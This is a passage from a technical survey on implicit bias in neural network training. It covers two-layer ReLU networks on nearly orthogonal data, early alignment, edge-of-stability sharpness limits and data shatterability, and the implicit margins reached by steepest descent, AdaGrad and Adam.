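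The examples a neuron fits thus depend on its random initialisation, the labels and which neurons grew earlier. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 orthogonal inputs, the loss dropped at the predicted times.

The same process explains why the norm is within a constant factor of the minimum. Each new neuron is active on about half of the remaining examples. If there are n positive labels of size 1, the lengths add up to roughly √(n/2) + √(n/4) + …, or about 2.4√n, while the minimum is √n. The theorem's constant is 5 rather than 2.4, and the theorem does not show how the norm falls as the network gets wider.

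Fitting the data takes far fewer neurons than minimising the norm. The probability that a neuron is active on a given example and has an output sign matching its label is 1/4, so the probability that none of m neurons meets both conditions is (3/4)ᵐ. With 64 examples and 31 neurons, there is less than a 1% chance that any example lacks such a neuron.

### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Exactly orthogonal inputs are rare. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) showed that a number of neurons proportional to log n is also enough to fit nearly orthogonal inputs. For 100 examples and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires 37 neurons. The off-diagonal part of the Gram matrix must be small, which is likely for random inputs when d exceeds a constant times n². Each example then affects its own prediction more than the other examples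 do, so at least one neuron with the right output sign stays active on it.

The theorem holds for any starting scale, but every output weight must start at least as large as the length of its neuron's input weight vector. The default initialisation in PyTorch, a widely used software library, almost never satisfies this condition. The theorem also doesn't identify which of the many solutions that fit the data training reaches.

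Lai and colleagues identify the solution, but only for one or two neurons with output weights fixed at +1 or −1. They analyse gradient descent from a small start at which every neuron is active on every example. The inputs are random, with variances λ₁, …, λ_d along their principal directions, and the labels are arbitrary numbers with sizes between y_min and y_max. The theorem requires

d₂ ≥ C₀²n²(y_max/y_min)² and d∞ ≥ C₀n^1.5(y_max/y_min),

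where d₂ and d∞ are the effective dimensions from linear classification and C₀ is an unspecified constant. These conditions are similar to those under which squared and logistic loss give the same linear classifier for every labelling. With high probability, the distance between the limit and the minimum-norm solution is then of order

√(n/‖λ‖₁), where ‖λ‖₁ = Σλⱼ.

The gap also has a lower bound of the same order, so the two solutions are close but not equal. The n in this formula counts only the examples whose labels have the opposite sign to the neuron's output weight, so for a single positive neuron the gap disappears if all the labels are positive.

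Suppose there are n = 100 examples with labels ±1, and each of the d = 1,000,000 coordinates has variance 1. Then d₂ and d∞ both equal 1,000,000, while n² is 10,000 and n^1.5 is 1,000, so the conditions hold if C₀ is at most 10. The gap is of order √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01.

### How the data select examples for each neuron

Lai and colleagues track two vectors for each neuron with weight vector w. The primal variables β = Xw are the neuron's inputs to the ReLU on the training examples. The dual variables α are the coefficients in w = Xᵀα, so β = XXᵀα. At each step, αᵢ changes in proportion to the error on example i if βᵢ is positive, and otherwise stays the same. When the Gram matrix XXᵀ is close to ‖λ‖₁ times the identity, βᵢ is close to ‖λ‖₁αᵢ, and both depend mostly on example i.

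Suppose half the labels in the example above are positive, and one positive neuron is trained from a tiny initialisation with step size 1/(2d). The first step moves β to about +0.5 on each positive-label example and −0.5 on each negative-label example. The other 99 examples together typically shift each value by only about 0.005, far too little to change its sign. The positive-label examples stay active, and their errors halve at every step. The negative-label examples are now inactive, so their coefficients stay at −1/(2d) for the rest of training. From the second step onwards, training is linear regression on the positive-label examples alone.

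The minimum-norm solution uses a different subset. It fits all the positive labels and holds the output at exactly zero on any negative-label example where it would otherwise be positive. Here that is about half of the negative examples, and which ones depends on small chance correlations between inputs. This solution lacks the frozen coefficients from the first step, which account for almost all of the gap and have a combined length of (1/(2d)) × √(50d), or about 0.0035.

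This gap is small in absolute terms but not relative to the weights. The minimum-norm solution has a length of only about √(50/d) ≈ 0.007, so the two weight vectors point roughly 27 degrees apart. Their predictions on a new random input are close mainly because both are near zero, typically below 0.01 in size, while the training labels are ±1.

The gap calculation leaves out the correlations between inputs, so exactly orthogonal inputs would give nearly the same result. Under gradient flow, β would stop near zero on the negative-label examples instead of overshooting to −0.5. The gap in this example therefore comes mainly from the finite step size, which the theorem requires to be within a constant factor of 1/‖λ‖₁.

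With two neurons of opposite sign, the positive one fits the positive labels and the negative one fits the negative labels. The all-active start matters in both cases. In simulations with random starts, a single neuron that began inactive on a positive-label example stayed inactive on it, and training ended at a local minimum. Lai and colleagues extend the result to more neurons only if different groups of neurons start active on separate sets of examples.

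### Classification with leaky ReLU

For classification, there are results for networks of any width. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, studied logistic loss with leaky ReLU, whose slope on negative numbers is γ. They fixed the output weights at ±1/√m, where m is the number of neurons, and trained only the hidden layer. If all inputs have about the same length, their theorem requires

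|xᵢ|² ≥ 3γ⁻³ n × (the largest |xⱼ·xₖ| between different inputs).

For 100 standard Gaussian inputs and γ = 0.5, this takes on the order of 100 million dimensions.

From any starting weights, gradient flow then converges in direction to a network in which all the neurons with positive output weights share one weight vector, v, and all those with negative output weights share another, u. The hidden weight matrix therefore has rank at most 2, however many neurons there are. This network has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. Every score is exactly 1, so every example is a support vector, as for linear classifiers in high dimensions.

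The network's decision boundary is linear, even though the network is not. If m₁ neurons are positive and m₂ are negative, the output is proportional to φ(m₁v·x) − φ(m₂u·x), where φ is the leaky ReLU. Since φ is strictly increasing, the output is positive exactly when (m₁v − m₂u)·x is positive. The margin of this linear classifier is within a constant factor of the largest possible. With equal numbers of positive and negative neurons and γ = 0.5, it is at least 75% of the largest.

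Whether this bias helps depends on the data. If the two classes are Gaussian clusters with opposite centres, the right boundary is linear. Frei and colleagues also consider four clusters with centres ±μ₁ and ±μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equally long. The label is positive if the input lies more along the μ₁ axis than the μ₂ axis. Every linear classifier is wrong half the time here. In high enough dimensions, gradient flow therefore fits all the training examples but does no better than chance on new ones, although a wide network could represent the correct rule.

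The limit takes infinitely long to reach, so Frei and colleagues also analysed gradient descent with a smoothed leaky ReLU and a small random initialisation. They found that the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) falls to a constant after a single step and stays bounded afterwards.

Frei and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on CIFAR10, whose images are not nearly orthogonal. The stable rank never fell below 74 with the standard initialisation, but fell to 3.25 when the initialisation was 50 times smaller. Training and test accuracy were almost the same despite the difference in rank. Their proofs rely on the slope of the leaky ReLU, and they conjecture that the linear boundary may not carry over to ordinary ReLU.

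### Correlated inputs and early alignment

The initial turning of small neurons also occurs when the inputs are not orthogonal. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analysed it for general datasets, both losses, and both ReLU and leaky ReLU. While predictions are close to zero, a neuron with a positive output weight turns in the direction that most increases

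G(w) = (1/n) Σ yₖσ(w·xₖ),

which measures how well the neuron's output matches the labels. A neuron with a negative output weight turns so as to decrease G. By the time the neurons become noticeable, most of them point along a few directions at which G is stationary, called extremal vectors. The main theorem assumes that G has no saddle points, and it needs a starting scale below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width.

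The Gram matrix affects how many extremal vectors there are. Orthogonal inputs give a number of order 2ⁿ, so the neurons can remain spread over many directions. Correlated inputs may give only one, as in a three-example problem from the same paper. One dataset that meets its conditions is:

- input (−0.9, 1), label 1
- input (0, 1), label 0.1
- input (0.9, 1), label 1

Two neurons can fit these examples exactly, with weight vectors of about (1.06, 0.05) and (−1.06, 0.05) and output weights of 1. But all three inputs have positive inner products with one another, and the only extremal vector is (0, 0.7), the average of yₖxₖ. Every positive neuron that is active on at least one example turns towards this vector and becomes active on all three. The network then behaves like a linear model on these examples and converges to the least-squares line, which predicts 0.7 for every example, with errors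 of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3.

A neuron with a positive output weight that is active only on the third example would reduce the loss, but no such neuron remains. A small neuron with a negative output weight cannot reduce the loss in any direction. Training therefore stops at a solution that does not fit the data. Boursier and Flammarion proved that this happens at every width, including in the infinite-width limit. Earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks fit their training data do not apply because they assumed either smooth activations or infinite data.

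Dana and colleagues note that nearly orthogonal inputs keep the neurons from all collapsing onto one direction, so their network can fit the data from any initialisation scale.

### When more examples prevent an exact fit

A large number of examples in a low dimension necessarily has many correlations. In Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, the labels are a linear function β*·x plus noise, and x and −x are equally likely. For a neuron active on half of the possible inputs, the average of yx over that half, counting the other half as zero, is

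½ E[xxᵀ]β*,

whichever half it is. With enough examples, the finite dataset comes close to this average for all directions at once. Positive neurons therefore align with E[xxᵀ]β* and negative ones with its opposite. Each group then converges to the least-squares fit on its own half of the data, and together they give a nearly linear function.

The theorem applies when n is at least of order d³ log d, again at any width. Training never fits the noise, however long it runs, and the excess test error shrinks like d/n. Boursier and Flammarion call this a simplicity bias rather than an implicit bias because the solution does not fit the training data exactly.

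The proof needs the restrictive assumptions that no input lies close to the boundary where β*·x = 0, that the covariance of the inputs is close to the identity, and that the initialisation scale is at most of order 1/d. Each output weight must also start at least twice as large as the length of its neuron's input weight vector. An experiment dropped the assumptions about the boundary and the output weights, using five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and 10,000 neurons with small Gaussian initial weights. With few training examples, the network fitted the noisy labels and had a much higher test loss than least squares. Beyond about 3,000 examples, it no longer fitted them, and its test loss was close to the noise level.

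The directions of the neurons changed as the theory predicts. The share of neurons whose cosine similarity with the least-squares solution was above 0.9 in absolute value rose from 31% with 500 examples to 91% with 5,000. The few neurons that were still not closely aligned with that solution slightly lowered the training loss and had little effect on the test loss.

Boursier and Flammarion saw similar behaviour with a smooth activation, with Adam and with a more complex target function. Other researchers have reported that larger models also stop fitting their training data once there are enough examples, but the cause is unclear. An alternative explanation is that large step sizes make exact fits unstable. In the two-layer experiments, the network still failed to fit the data when the steps were very small, so early alignment can apparently produce the effect without large steps.

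## How does a large step size turn the layout of the data into a constraint on the network?

Large steps and early alignment limit what a network can learn in different ways. Large steps prevent gradient descent from settling where the training loss curves too sharply. For two-layer ReLU networks, this limit on curvature implies a limit on the weights, and the positions of the training inputs determine how strict it is for each neuron. The limit is tight for a neuron whose boundary passes through the middle of the data, and almost absent for one that is active on only a few outlying points.

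### Why large steps rule out sharp minima

Suppose the training loss is ½aw² for a single weight w, where a is positive. The gradient is aw, so a step of size η takes w to

w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w.

If a is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, and w converges to the minimum at zero. If a is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

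With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. On a quadratic loss, movement along each eigenvector follows the one-weight formula, with the eigenvalue in place of a. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, determines whether gradient descent is stable. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eigenvalues 20 and 1. A step size of 0.09 multiplies the errors along the two eigenvectors by −0.8 and 0.91 at each step, so both shrink. A step size of 0.11 multiplies them by −1.2 and 0.89, so the first grows without limit.

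The training loss of a neural network is approximately quadratic near a typical minimum, so gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. This limit rules out the sharper minima but does not rank the rest.

### The edge of stability

The limit matters because training usually does not stay in flat regions, as Cohen and colleagues found. When they trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tended to keep rising as long as it was below 2/η, a pattern they named progressive sharpening. In a VGG network (a type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR10 with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Only step sizes below about 0.0009 would be stable at that peak.

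With larger steps, the sharpness reaches 2/η during training. In a smaller network with a step size of 0.01, this happened at a sharpness of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, and after about 215 steps the training loss spiked. On a quadratic loss, the oscillation would have kept growing. Here the loss soon began falling again, though unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

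The oscillation brings the sharpness back down. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector and λ the sharpness, which varies with the other weights. The training loss contains a term ½λx². As the oscillation grows, so does this term, and gradient descent reduces it by moving the other weights towards lower λ. Once λ is below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and sharpening resumes. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) analysed this cycle but assumed progressive sharpening and did not explain its cause. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives a continuous-time model that reproduces the spikes in the loss and the oscillations in sharpness.

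Cohen and colleagues showed that the step size was holding the sharpness down. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new limit.

Other optimisers have different thresholds. On a quadratic, with the momentum coefficient at its common setting of 0.9, Polyak momentum raises the threshold to 3.8/η and Nesterov momentum lowers it to about 1.36/η. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports that under several full-batch optimisers, including Adam, the sharpness settles at levels that differ systematically from the theoretical thresholds. Under stochastic gradient descent, larger steps and smaller batches keep the sharpness lower, but it does not level off at a fixed value.

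### From sharpness to a weighted path norm

Write a network with one hidden layer as

f(x) = Σₖ vₖσ(wₖ·x − bₖ) + c,

where σ is ReLU. The slope of f changes abruptly at each neuron's boundary, where wₖ·x = bₖ, and the size of the change is |vₖ||wₖ|. The sum of these products over all neurons is the path norm.

Let u = w/|w| be a neuron's direction and t = b/|w| its threshold, so that it is active on inputs with u·x > t. Three quantities describe the training inputs on which it is active:

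- p, the fraction of all training inputs that they make up
- z, their average distance from the boundary
- x̄, their average position

When the network fits the data exactly and the training loss L is half the mean squared error, the Hessian is the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the examples. Here ∇f(xᵢ) lists the slopes of the prediction on example i with respect to each weight. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average ∇f. The output bias c contributes 1 to this squared length, and each neuron contributes

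p²(|w|²z² + v²(1 + |x̄|²)) ≥ 2|v||w| p²z√(1 + |x̄|²).

The sharpness is therefore at least 1 + 2Σ|vₖ||wₖ|g̃(uₖ, tₖ), where

g̃(u, t) = p²z√(1 + |x̄|²).

The weight function g(u, t) is the smaller of g̃(u, t) and g̃(−u, −t). The second value is for the neuron's mirror image, which is active on the other side of the same boundary. Replacing a neuron with its mirror image changes f only by a linear function, so both bend f equally.

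Nacson, Mulayoff and Ongie (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, derived a limit of this kind for inputs with many coordinates. They also proved that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate every function, although unrestricted ones can. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended the result to networks that do not fit the data exactly. If the sharpness is at most 2/η and no input is longer than R, then

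Σₖ |vₖ||wₖ| g(uₖ, tₖ) ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L).

The left side is a path norm in which the data determine how much each neuron counts. The formula for g uses the training inputs but not the labels, so one can compute it without training the network, unlike the trivial data-dependent regulariser. However, the bound only limits the weights, and many very different networks can satisfy it.

### Why a neuron active on a few outliers is barely constrained

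Suppose 100 training inputs each have a single coordinate, with 50 at −1, 49 at 1 and one at 3. If the step size is 0.1 and the network fits the data exactly, the right side of the limit is 9.5.

A neuron with its boundary at 0 has half the data on each side. Its mirror image gives the smaller value, with p = 0.5, z = 1 and x̄ = −1, so g is 0.25 × √2 ≈ 0.35. Even if this neuron accounted for the whole allowance, |v||w| could be at most about 27. A neuron with its boundary at 2 that is active only on the input at 3 has p = 0.01, z = 1 and x̄ = 3, so g is 0.0001 × √10 ≈ 0.0003 and the limit on |v||w| is about 30,000.

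The second figure is too high because the derivation replaced an average of squares with the square of an average, which discards most of the curvature when a neuron is rarely active. Calculating the Hessian directly for each neuron on its own, with its two layers scaled to minimise the curvature, gives limits of about 12 for the central neuron and 316 for the outlying one. The outlying neuron can still bend the function about 25 times as sharply as the central one.

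Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, that a rarely active neuron's boundary stays in place during training once the neuron has helped to fit the few points that activate it. The errors on those points are then small, and so is the gradient that could move the boundary back towards the rest of the data.

For logistic loss, *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) derives a similar bound for inputs with one coordinate, but its weight function uses only the uncertain examples, those on which the size of the network's output is below a chosen threshold. The bound is proportional to the total number of examples divided by the number of uncertain ones, so it loosens as the network becomes confident on more examples.

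### Splitting the inputs by depth

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues use half-space depth, which measures how central a point is, to get from this limit to a guarantee about new data. A point's depth is the smallest fraction of the data on either side of any hyperplane through it, counting points on the hyperplane itself. In the example above, the input at 3 has depth 0.01 and all the others have depth 0.5.

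For a threshold T, the deep region is the set of points with depth at least T. A neuron can bend the function inside this region only if the neuron's boundary crosses it. At least a fraction T of the data then lies on each side of the boundary, which keeps g above some positive value g_min(T). Dividing the limit by g_min(T) gives a limit on the ordinary path norm of these neurons, for which researchers already had guarantees. All other neurons are linear throughout the deep region.

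In the shallow region the limit is too weak to help. The proof simply assumes the worst possible error there and multiplies it by the probability that a new input falls in the region. Let the generalisation gap be the difference between the average loss on the training data and on new data. For inputs with d coordinates, up to constants and logarithms, the gap is then at most

P(shallow) + g_min(T)^(−d/(2d+3)) × n^(−(d+3)/(4d+6)).

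Raising T shrinks the second term but enlarges the shallow region, so the proof uses the T that balances these two effects. The result is strongest when most of the data are deep.

### Which layouts allow memorisation

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues use the term data shatterability for how easily neuron boundaries can cut a dataset into many small, separate groups. If the dataset is easy to cut up this way, each group can have its own rarely active neurons, and the limit on sharpness does little to prevent memorisation.

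Inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional ball are easy to shatter. In ten dimensions, about 65% of the ball's volume lies within 0.1 of its surface, and g shrinks like (1 − |t|)¹² as a neuron's boundary approaches the surface. Liang, Qiao and colleagues proved that the gap for stable networks shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), and that no guarantee covering all stable networks can be better than n^(−2/(d+1)). Both rates become slower as the dimension grows. For networks trained with weight decay, an explicit penalty on squared weights, the corresponding guarantee is about n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

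One experiment used 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a step size of 0.9, the sharpness oscillated around 2.2, as expected, but each neuron was active on at most 10% of the data. The error relative to the true function was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had learned the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055. The comparison changed two settings at once, but the experiment still shows that a flat solution can fit noise.

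Liang, Cloninger and colleagues then varied how close the inputs lie to the unit sphere, using distributions in which the probability of being within ε of the sphere is ε^α. When α = 5, only 0.001% of inputs lie within 0.1 of it, compared with 79% when α = 0.1. In five dimensions, the guaranteed gap shrinks like n^(−0.14) when α = 5 and n^(−0.01) when α = 0.1, so halving it takes 128 times as much data in the first case and about 2¹⁰⁴ times as much in the second. In experiments with four values of α, error fell faster when α was larger, as predicted. The theory does not predict the actual rates closely, because the guaranteed rates are far from those proved impossible.

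On the sphere itself the guarantee disappears. A hyperplane can cut off any one point from all the others, so a network can have one neuron for each example. Give each of these neurons an output weight of ±1 and scale its input weights so that it produces the right label. An example with label y then contributes only (y² + 2)/n to the curvature, because no other example activates its neuron. If the labels are at most D in size, the total sharpness is at most

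1 + (D² + 2)/n.

With 1,000 examples and labels of size at most 1, this is 1.003, so the memorising network is stable for any step size up to about 1.99. Every exact fit with an output bias has a sharpness of at least 1, so this network is almost as flat as possible. The construction works for arbitrary labels, including random ones, but it needs neurons with their own thresholds. If every boundary must pass through the origin and the inputs are uniform on the sphere, a guarantee of about n^(−1/4) holds again.

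### Low-dimensional structure

Real inputs rarely fill a ball or a sphere evenly. Suppose instead that they come from J balls, each of dimension m and lying in its own flat subspace of a space with d dimensions. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues proved that the gap then shrinks like

n^(−1/(2m+4)),

whatever the value of d. Within one subspace, only the part of a neuron's weight vector that lies along the subspace affects whether the neuron is active. If the subspace is a line, for example, the neuron's boundary meets it at a single point, so there are far fewer ways to isolate a small group of inputs than in the surrounding space.

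The improvement is in the exponent, but the constants may still depend on d, and the bound includes a factor of J^(4/m), which is 160,000 for 20 lines. Halving the rate term takes 64 times as many examples when the intrinsic dimension m is 1, and about 17 million times as many when m is 10.

The experiments support the prediction about dimension more directly. With inputs on 20 lines, error fell with more examples at nearly the same rate in 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions. Another experiment compared 2,000 inputs on 20 lines with 2,000 inputs on a sphere, both in 50 dimensions. Both runs used the same network, initialisation and step size of 0.4, and the sharpness oscillated around 5 in both. On the sphere, the network memorised the data almost completely. Most neurons were active on less than 10% of the data, and the error relative to the true function was 1.02, about equal to the noise variance.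 On the lines, the network memorised very little, many neurons were active on 10% to 40% of the data, and the error was 0.07.

A similar contrast appeared with real images. A network with 512 hidden neurons fitted the noise within a few hundred steps when trained on 30,000 Gaussian inputs with noisy labels. When it was trained on 30,000 MNIST digits with labels from the same rule, its error relative to the true function began to rise only after thousands of steps. Digits with low half-space depth had larger errors, which is consistent with the theory. But the Gaussian inputs had about three times the norm of the images, which by itself affects how quickly gradient descent learns, so the layout of the data may not account for the whole difference.

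Liang, Cloninger and colleagues also propose a single index of shatterability, based on how much of the data lies at each depth. It works best for distributions that look the same in every direction. It overstates how easy it is to shatter inputs that lie on a few lines in a large space, because many of them have low depth even though few boundaries can separate them. The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer.

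### Norm against sharpness

Rarely active neurons can have large weights without adding much sharpness, so a limit on sharpness does not necessarily keep the weights small. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, found that larger steps tend to produce larger weights. They trained the same network from the same starting weights with many different step sizes, stopping each run at the same training loss. The basic experiments used 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR10 and two hidden layers of 200 neurons. Others used the full datasets, convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

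The results changed abruptly at a critical step size of about

η_c = 2/s,

where s is the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches before the same training loss. Below η_c, the final norm and sharpness were nearly the same as under gradient flow. Above it, the final sharpness fell in proportion to 1/η and the norm rose, sometimes after a brief dip. The pattern held for several norms. Because s depends on the data, the architecture, the initialisation and the stopping point, so does η_c. A step size that leaves the outcome unchanged on one dataset can change it on another.

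The trade-off already appears in a diagonal linear network with one training example. Take the earlier input (1, 2) with label 5, and let the effective weights be βⱼ = wⱼ². At an exact fit, half the squared loss has sharpness

4Σβⱼxⱼ² = 4(β₁ + 4β₂).

The solution with the smallest sum of weights, (0, 2.5), has a sharpness of 40. The flattest solution with no negative weights, (5, 0), has a sharpness of 20 and twice the sum. Gradient flow from tiny initial weights ends near (0, 2.5), but gradient descent cannot settle there if the step size is above 0.05. Suppose the true weights are (3, 1), as before, which lie between these two solutions and have a sharpness of 28. If training ends at a solution exactly at the sharpness limit, a step size of about 0.071 recovers the true weights, while smaller and larger steps do not.

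Matveev and colleagues proved that, for any single input with positive coordinates, the solution with the lowest norm puts all its weight on the largest coordinate, while the flattest solution puts it all on the smallest. In their simulations with noisy labels and equal true weights, test error was lowest at an intermediate step size. The flattest solution was worse than the one with the lowest norm, but gradient descent diverged before the steps were large enough to reach the flattest solution.

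In the neural networks, the lowest test error never coincided with the minimum norm. Whenever the error changed steadily with step size, it fell as the steps got larger. On the 5,000 MNIST images with squared loss, the error was lowest at an intermediate step size. CIFAR10 showed a weaker form of this pattern with cross-entropy loss (the version of logistic loss for several classes), but not with squared loss. These results count against the idea that networks trained by gradient descent predict well simply because their weights are small. They are weaker evidence that a balance between norm and sharpness is the cause, because changing the step size also changes the rest of the training path. All the runs used full-batch gradient descent.

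### Different effects on different training examples

Sharpness is a single number for the whole network, but limiting it affects some training examples more than others. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR10 pictures of cars and trucks. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, they split the run in two. One branch kept its step size and stayed at the edge of stability, while the other halved it, which doubled the limit and let the sharpness rise again. They compared the branches at equal values of the step size times the number of steps.

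They followed four groups of 50 pictures:

- typical pictures with correct labels
- pictures near the border between the two classes
- pictures moved far from their class average, all along the line joining the two averages
- typical pictures with the wrong label

With squared loss, staying at the edge of stability sped up learning on the displaced and mislabelled pictures and slowed it on the typical and borderline ones. The limit on sharpness therefore helped the network fit wrong labels sooner during this period.

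Kwag and colleagues find that a group benefits only if its average gradient lines up with the top eigenvector of the Hessian and stays large. To test the first condition, they moved the displaced pictures the same distance as before but in random directions. The group's gradient no longer lined up with the eigenvector, and most of its advantage disappeared. To test the second, they switched to cross-entropy loss, under which gradients shrink as the network becomes confident. The displaced pictures then lost their advantage, and only the mislabelled ones still benefited.

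Unaltered pictures showed a weaker version of the pattern. The rank correlation between a picture's distance from its class average and its gradient's alignment with the top eigenvector rose from near zero (−0.11) before the edge of stability to 0.39 at the edge. In a small controlled test, outliers displaced in a shared direction also produced rarely active neurons with large weights, similar to those Liang, Qiao and colleagues had found.

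Which group benefits depends on the data. With cats and dogs instead of cars and trucks, the borderline pictures were the farthest from their class averages, and they gained the most. The network that stayed at the edge was also harder to fool with small deliberate changes to borderline test pictures. When the researchers moved the displaced group farther out, that group gained the most, and the network at the edge became easier to fool than the other network. These robustness results come from a single random seed, and the differences between groups weakened as the number of classes grew.

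## Can the structure of the inputs reverse which optimiser generalises better?

At least for linear classifiers whose inputs are matrices, rearranging the part of each input that carries no information about the label can reverse which of two optimisers generalises better. This is possible because optimisers use different measures of step size, and so reach different solutions on the same data.

### Each norm has its own margin

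Gradient descent lowers the training loss as fast as possible for a step of a given Euclidean length. Steepest descent extends this idea to any norm. If g is the gradient, each step is a multiple of the vector v that minimises

g·v + ½‖v‖².

With the ℓ2 norm, v is −g, which gives gradient descent. With the ℓ1 norm, it is best to change only the weight with the largest slope, which gives coordinate descent. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so once one weight moves, moving the others equally far does not increase the norm. All the weights then move by the same amount and only the signs of the slopes matter, which gives sign descent.

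Gunasekar and colleagues proved that on separable data with exponential loss, steepest descent maximises the margin in its own norm. That is, from any starting point and with small enough steps, the lowest score divided by ‖w‖ tends to its largest possible value. For a single example with input (1, 2) and label +1, gradient descent tends to the direction (1, 2), coordinate descent to (0, 1) and sign descent to (1, 1). Sign descent therefore classifies the new input (3, −2) as positive, while the other two classify it as negative.

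On some datasets the choice of norm makes no difference. Suppose the inputs are (−1, 2) and (2, −1), both with label +1. If a weight vector gives both examples a score of at least 1, both of its weights must be at least 1, so (1, 1) is the best direction in all three norms.

Squared loss has no equally general rule. Gunasekar and colleagues tried steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm on a problem with two training examples and three weights. The end point depended on the step size, and even with tiny steps it was not the solution with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2026) studies a broad family of methods that transform the gradient before each step, and finds that their end point also generally depends on the step size. But methods that keep every step in the span of the inputs, such as gradient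 clipping, still end where gradient descent does.

### Norms built from past gradients

AdaGrad divides the step for each weight by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. On separable data the gradients shrink so quickly that this sum stays finite, as Gunasekar and colleagues showed, so the early gradients never lose their influence. Qian and Qian (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of AdaGrad on Separable Data*, proved that the weights converge in direction to the solution of

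minimise Σⱼ sⱼwⱼ² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i,

where sⱼ is the square root of the sum of weight j's squared gradients over the whole of training.

The inputs affect this norm through the sⱼ. With the single input (1, 2), every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so s₂ is twice s₁ and the solution points along (1, 1). Any single input with two positive entries gives the same direction. Changing the input slightly, from (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1), turns AdaGrad's limit by 90 degrees, from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), but turns gradient descent's limit by only about one degree. Gunasekar and colleagues concluded that AdaGrad's limit also depends on the starting point and step size, although Qian and Qian considered this unresolved.

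Adam scales its steps by dividing a running average of recent gradients by the root of a running average of their squares. Late in full-batch training, the gradient changes little over the period these averages cover, so each coordinate of this ratio is close to +1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign descent. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved that full-batch Adam reaches the largest ℓ∞ margin when the step sizes shrink to zero slowly enough. With the best step-size schedule they considered, the gap to the largest margin falls roughly like t^(−1/3), far faster than the 1/log t of plain gradient descent.

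Their proof omits a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, which Adam adds to the denominator for numerical stability. After enough training, the gradients become negligible beside this constant, and Adam becomes a form of gradient descent that maximises the ℓ2 margin. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, observed this change in experiments, but only after unrealistically long training. The ℓ∞ result is therefore probably more relevant to full-batch Adam.

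### Adam with one example per step

In practice, Adam uses small batches, and this can make its bias depend on the data. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied the extreme case of one example per step. The denominator then averages the squares of the individual gradients, instead of squaring their average. If this average has a long memory, one pass through the data changes w by approximately a multiple of

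−Σᵢ gᵢ / √(Σᵢ gᵢ²),

where gᵢ is the gradient from example i and the operations apply to each coordinate separately.

If a single example supplies almost all of the gradient, each coordinate of this ratio is close to ±1, as in sign descent. If all entries of each input have the same absolute value, the denominator is the same for every coordinate, so the step is proportional to the gradient.

The inputs can determine which margin Adam maximises when it uses one example per step. One dataset consists of the inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all with label +1. Baek and colleagues proved that, for data of this kind, Adam with one example per step converges to the ℓ2 max-margin solution, which here has direction (19, 13, 11, 5). Full-batch Adam instead maximises the ℓ∞ margin, which on this dataset requires the first two weights to be equal and the fourth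 to be at most an eighth as large. On another dataset, whose input matrix has 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else, Adam with one example per step converged to (1, 1, 1, 1), the direction with the largest ℓ∞ margin.

On ten Gaussian inputs with 50 coordinates, it converged to neither solution. Baek and colleagues describe the limit in general as the solution of

minimise Σⱼ mⱼwⱼ² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i, where mⱼ = √(Σᵢ cᵢ²xᵢⱼ²).

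Here cᵢ is the share of example i among the support vectors that determine the solution. The norm depends on these shares, and the shares depend on the solution, so the shares and the solution have to be found together. One can guess the shares, solve the problem, update the shares and repeat. On the Gaussian data, this procedure correctly predicted the direction that training reached.

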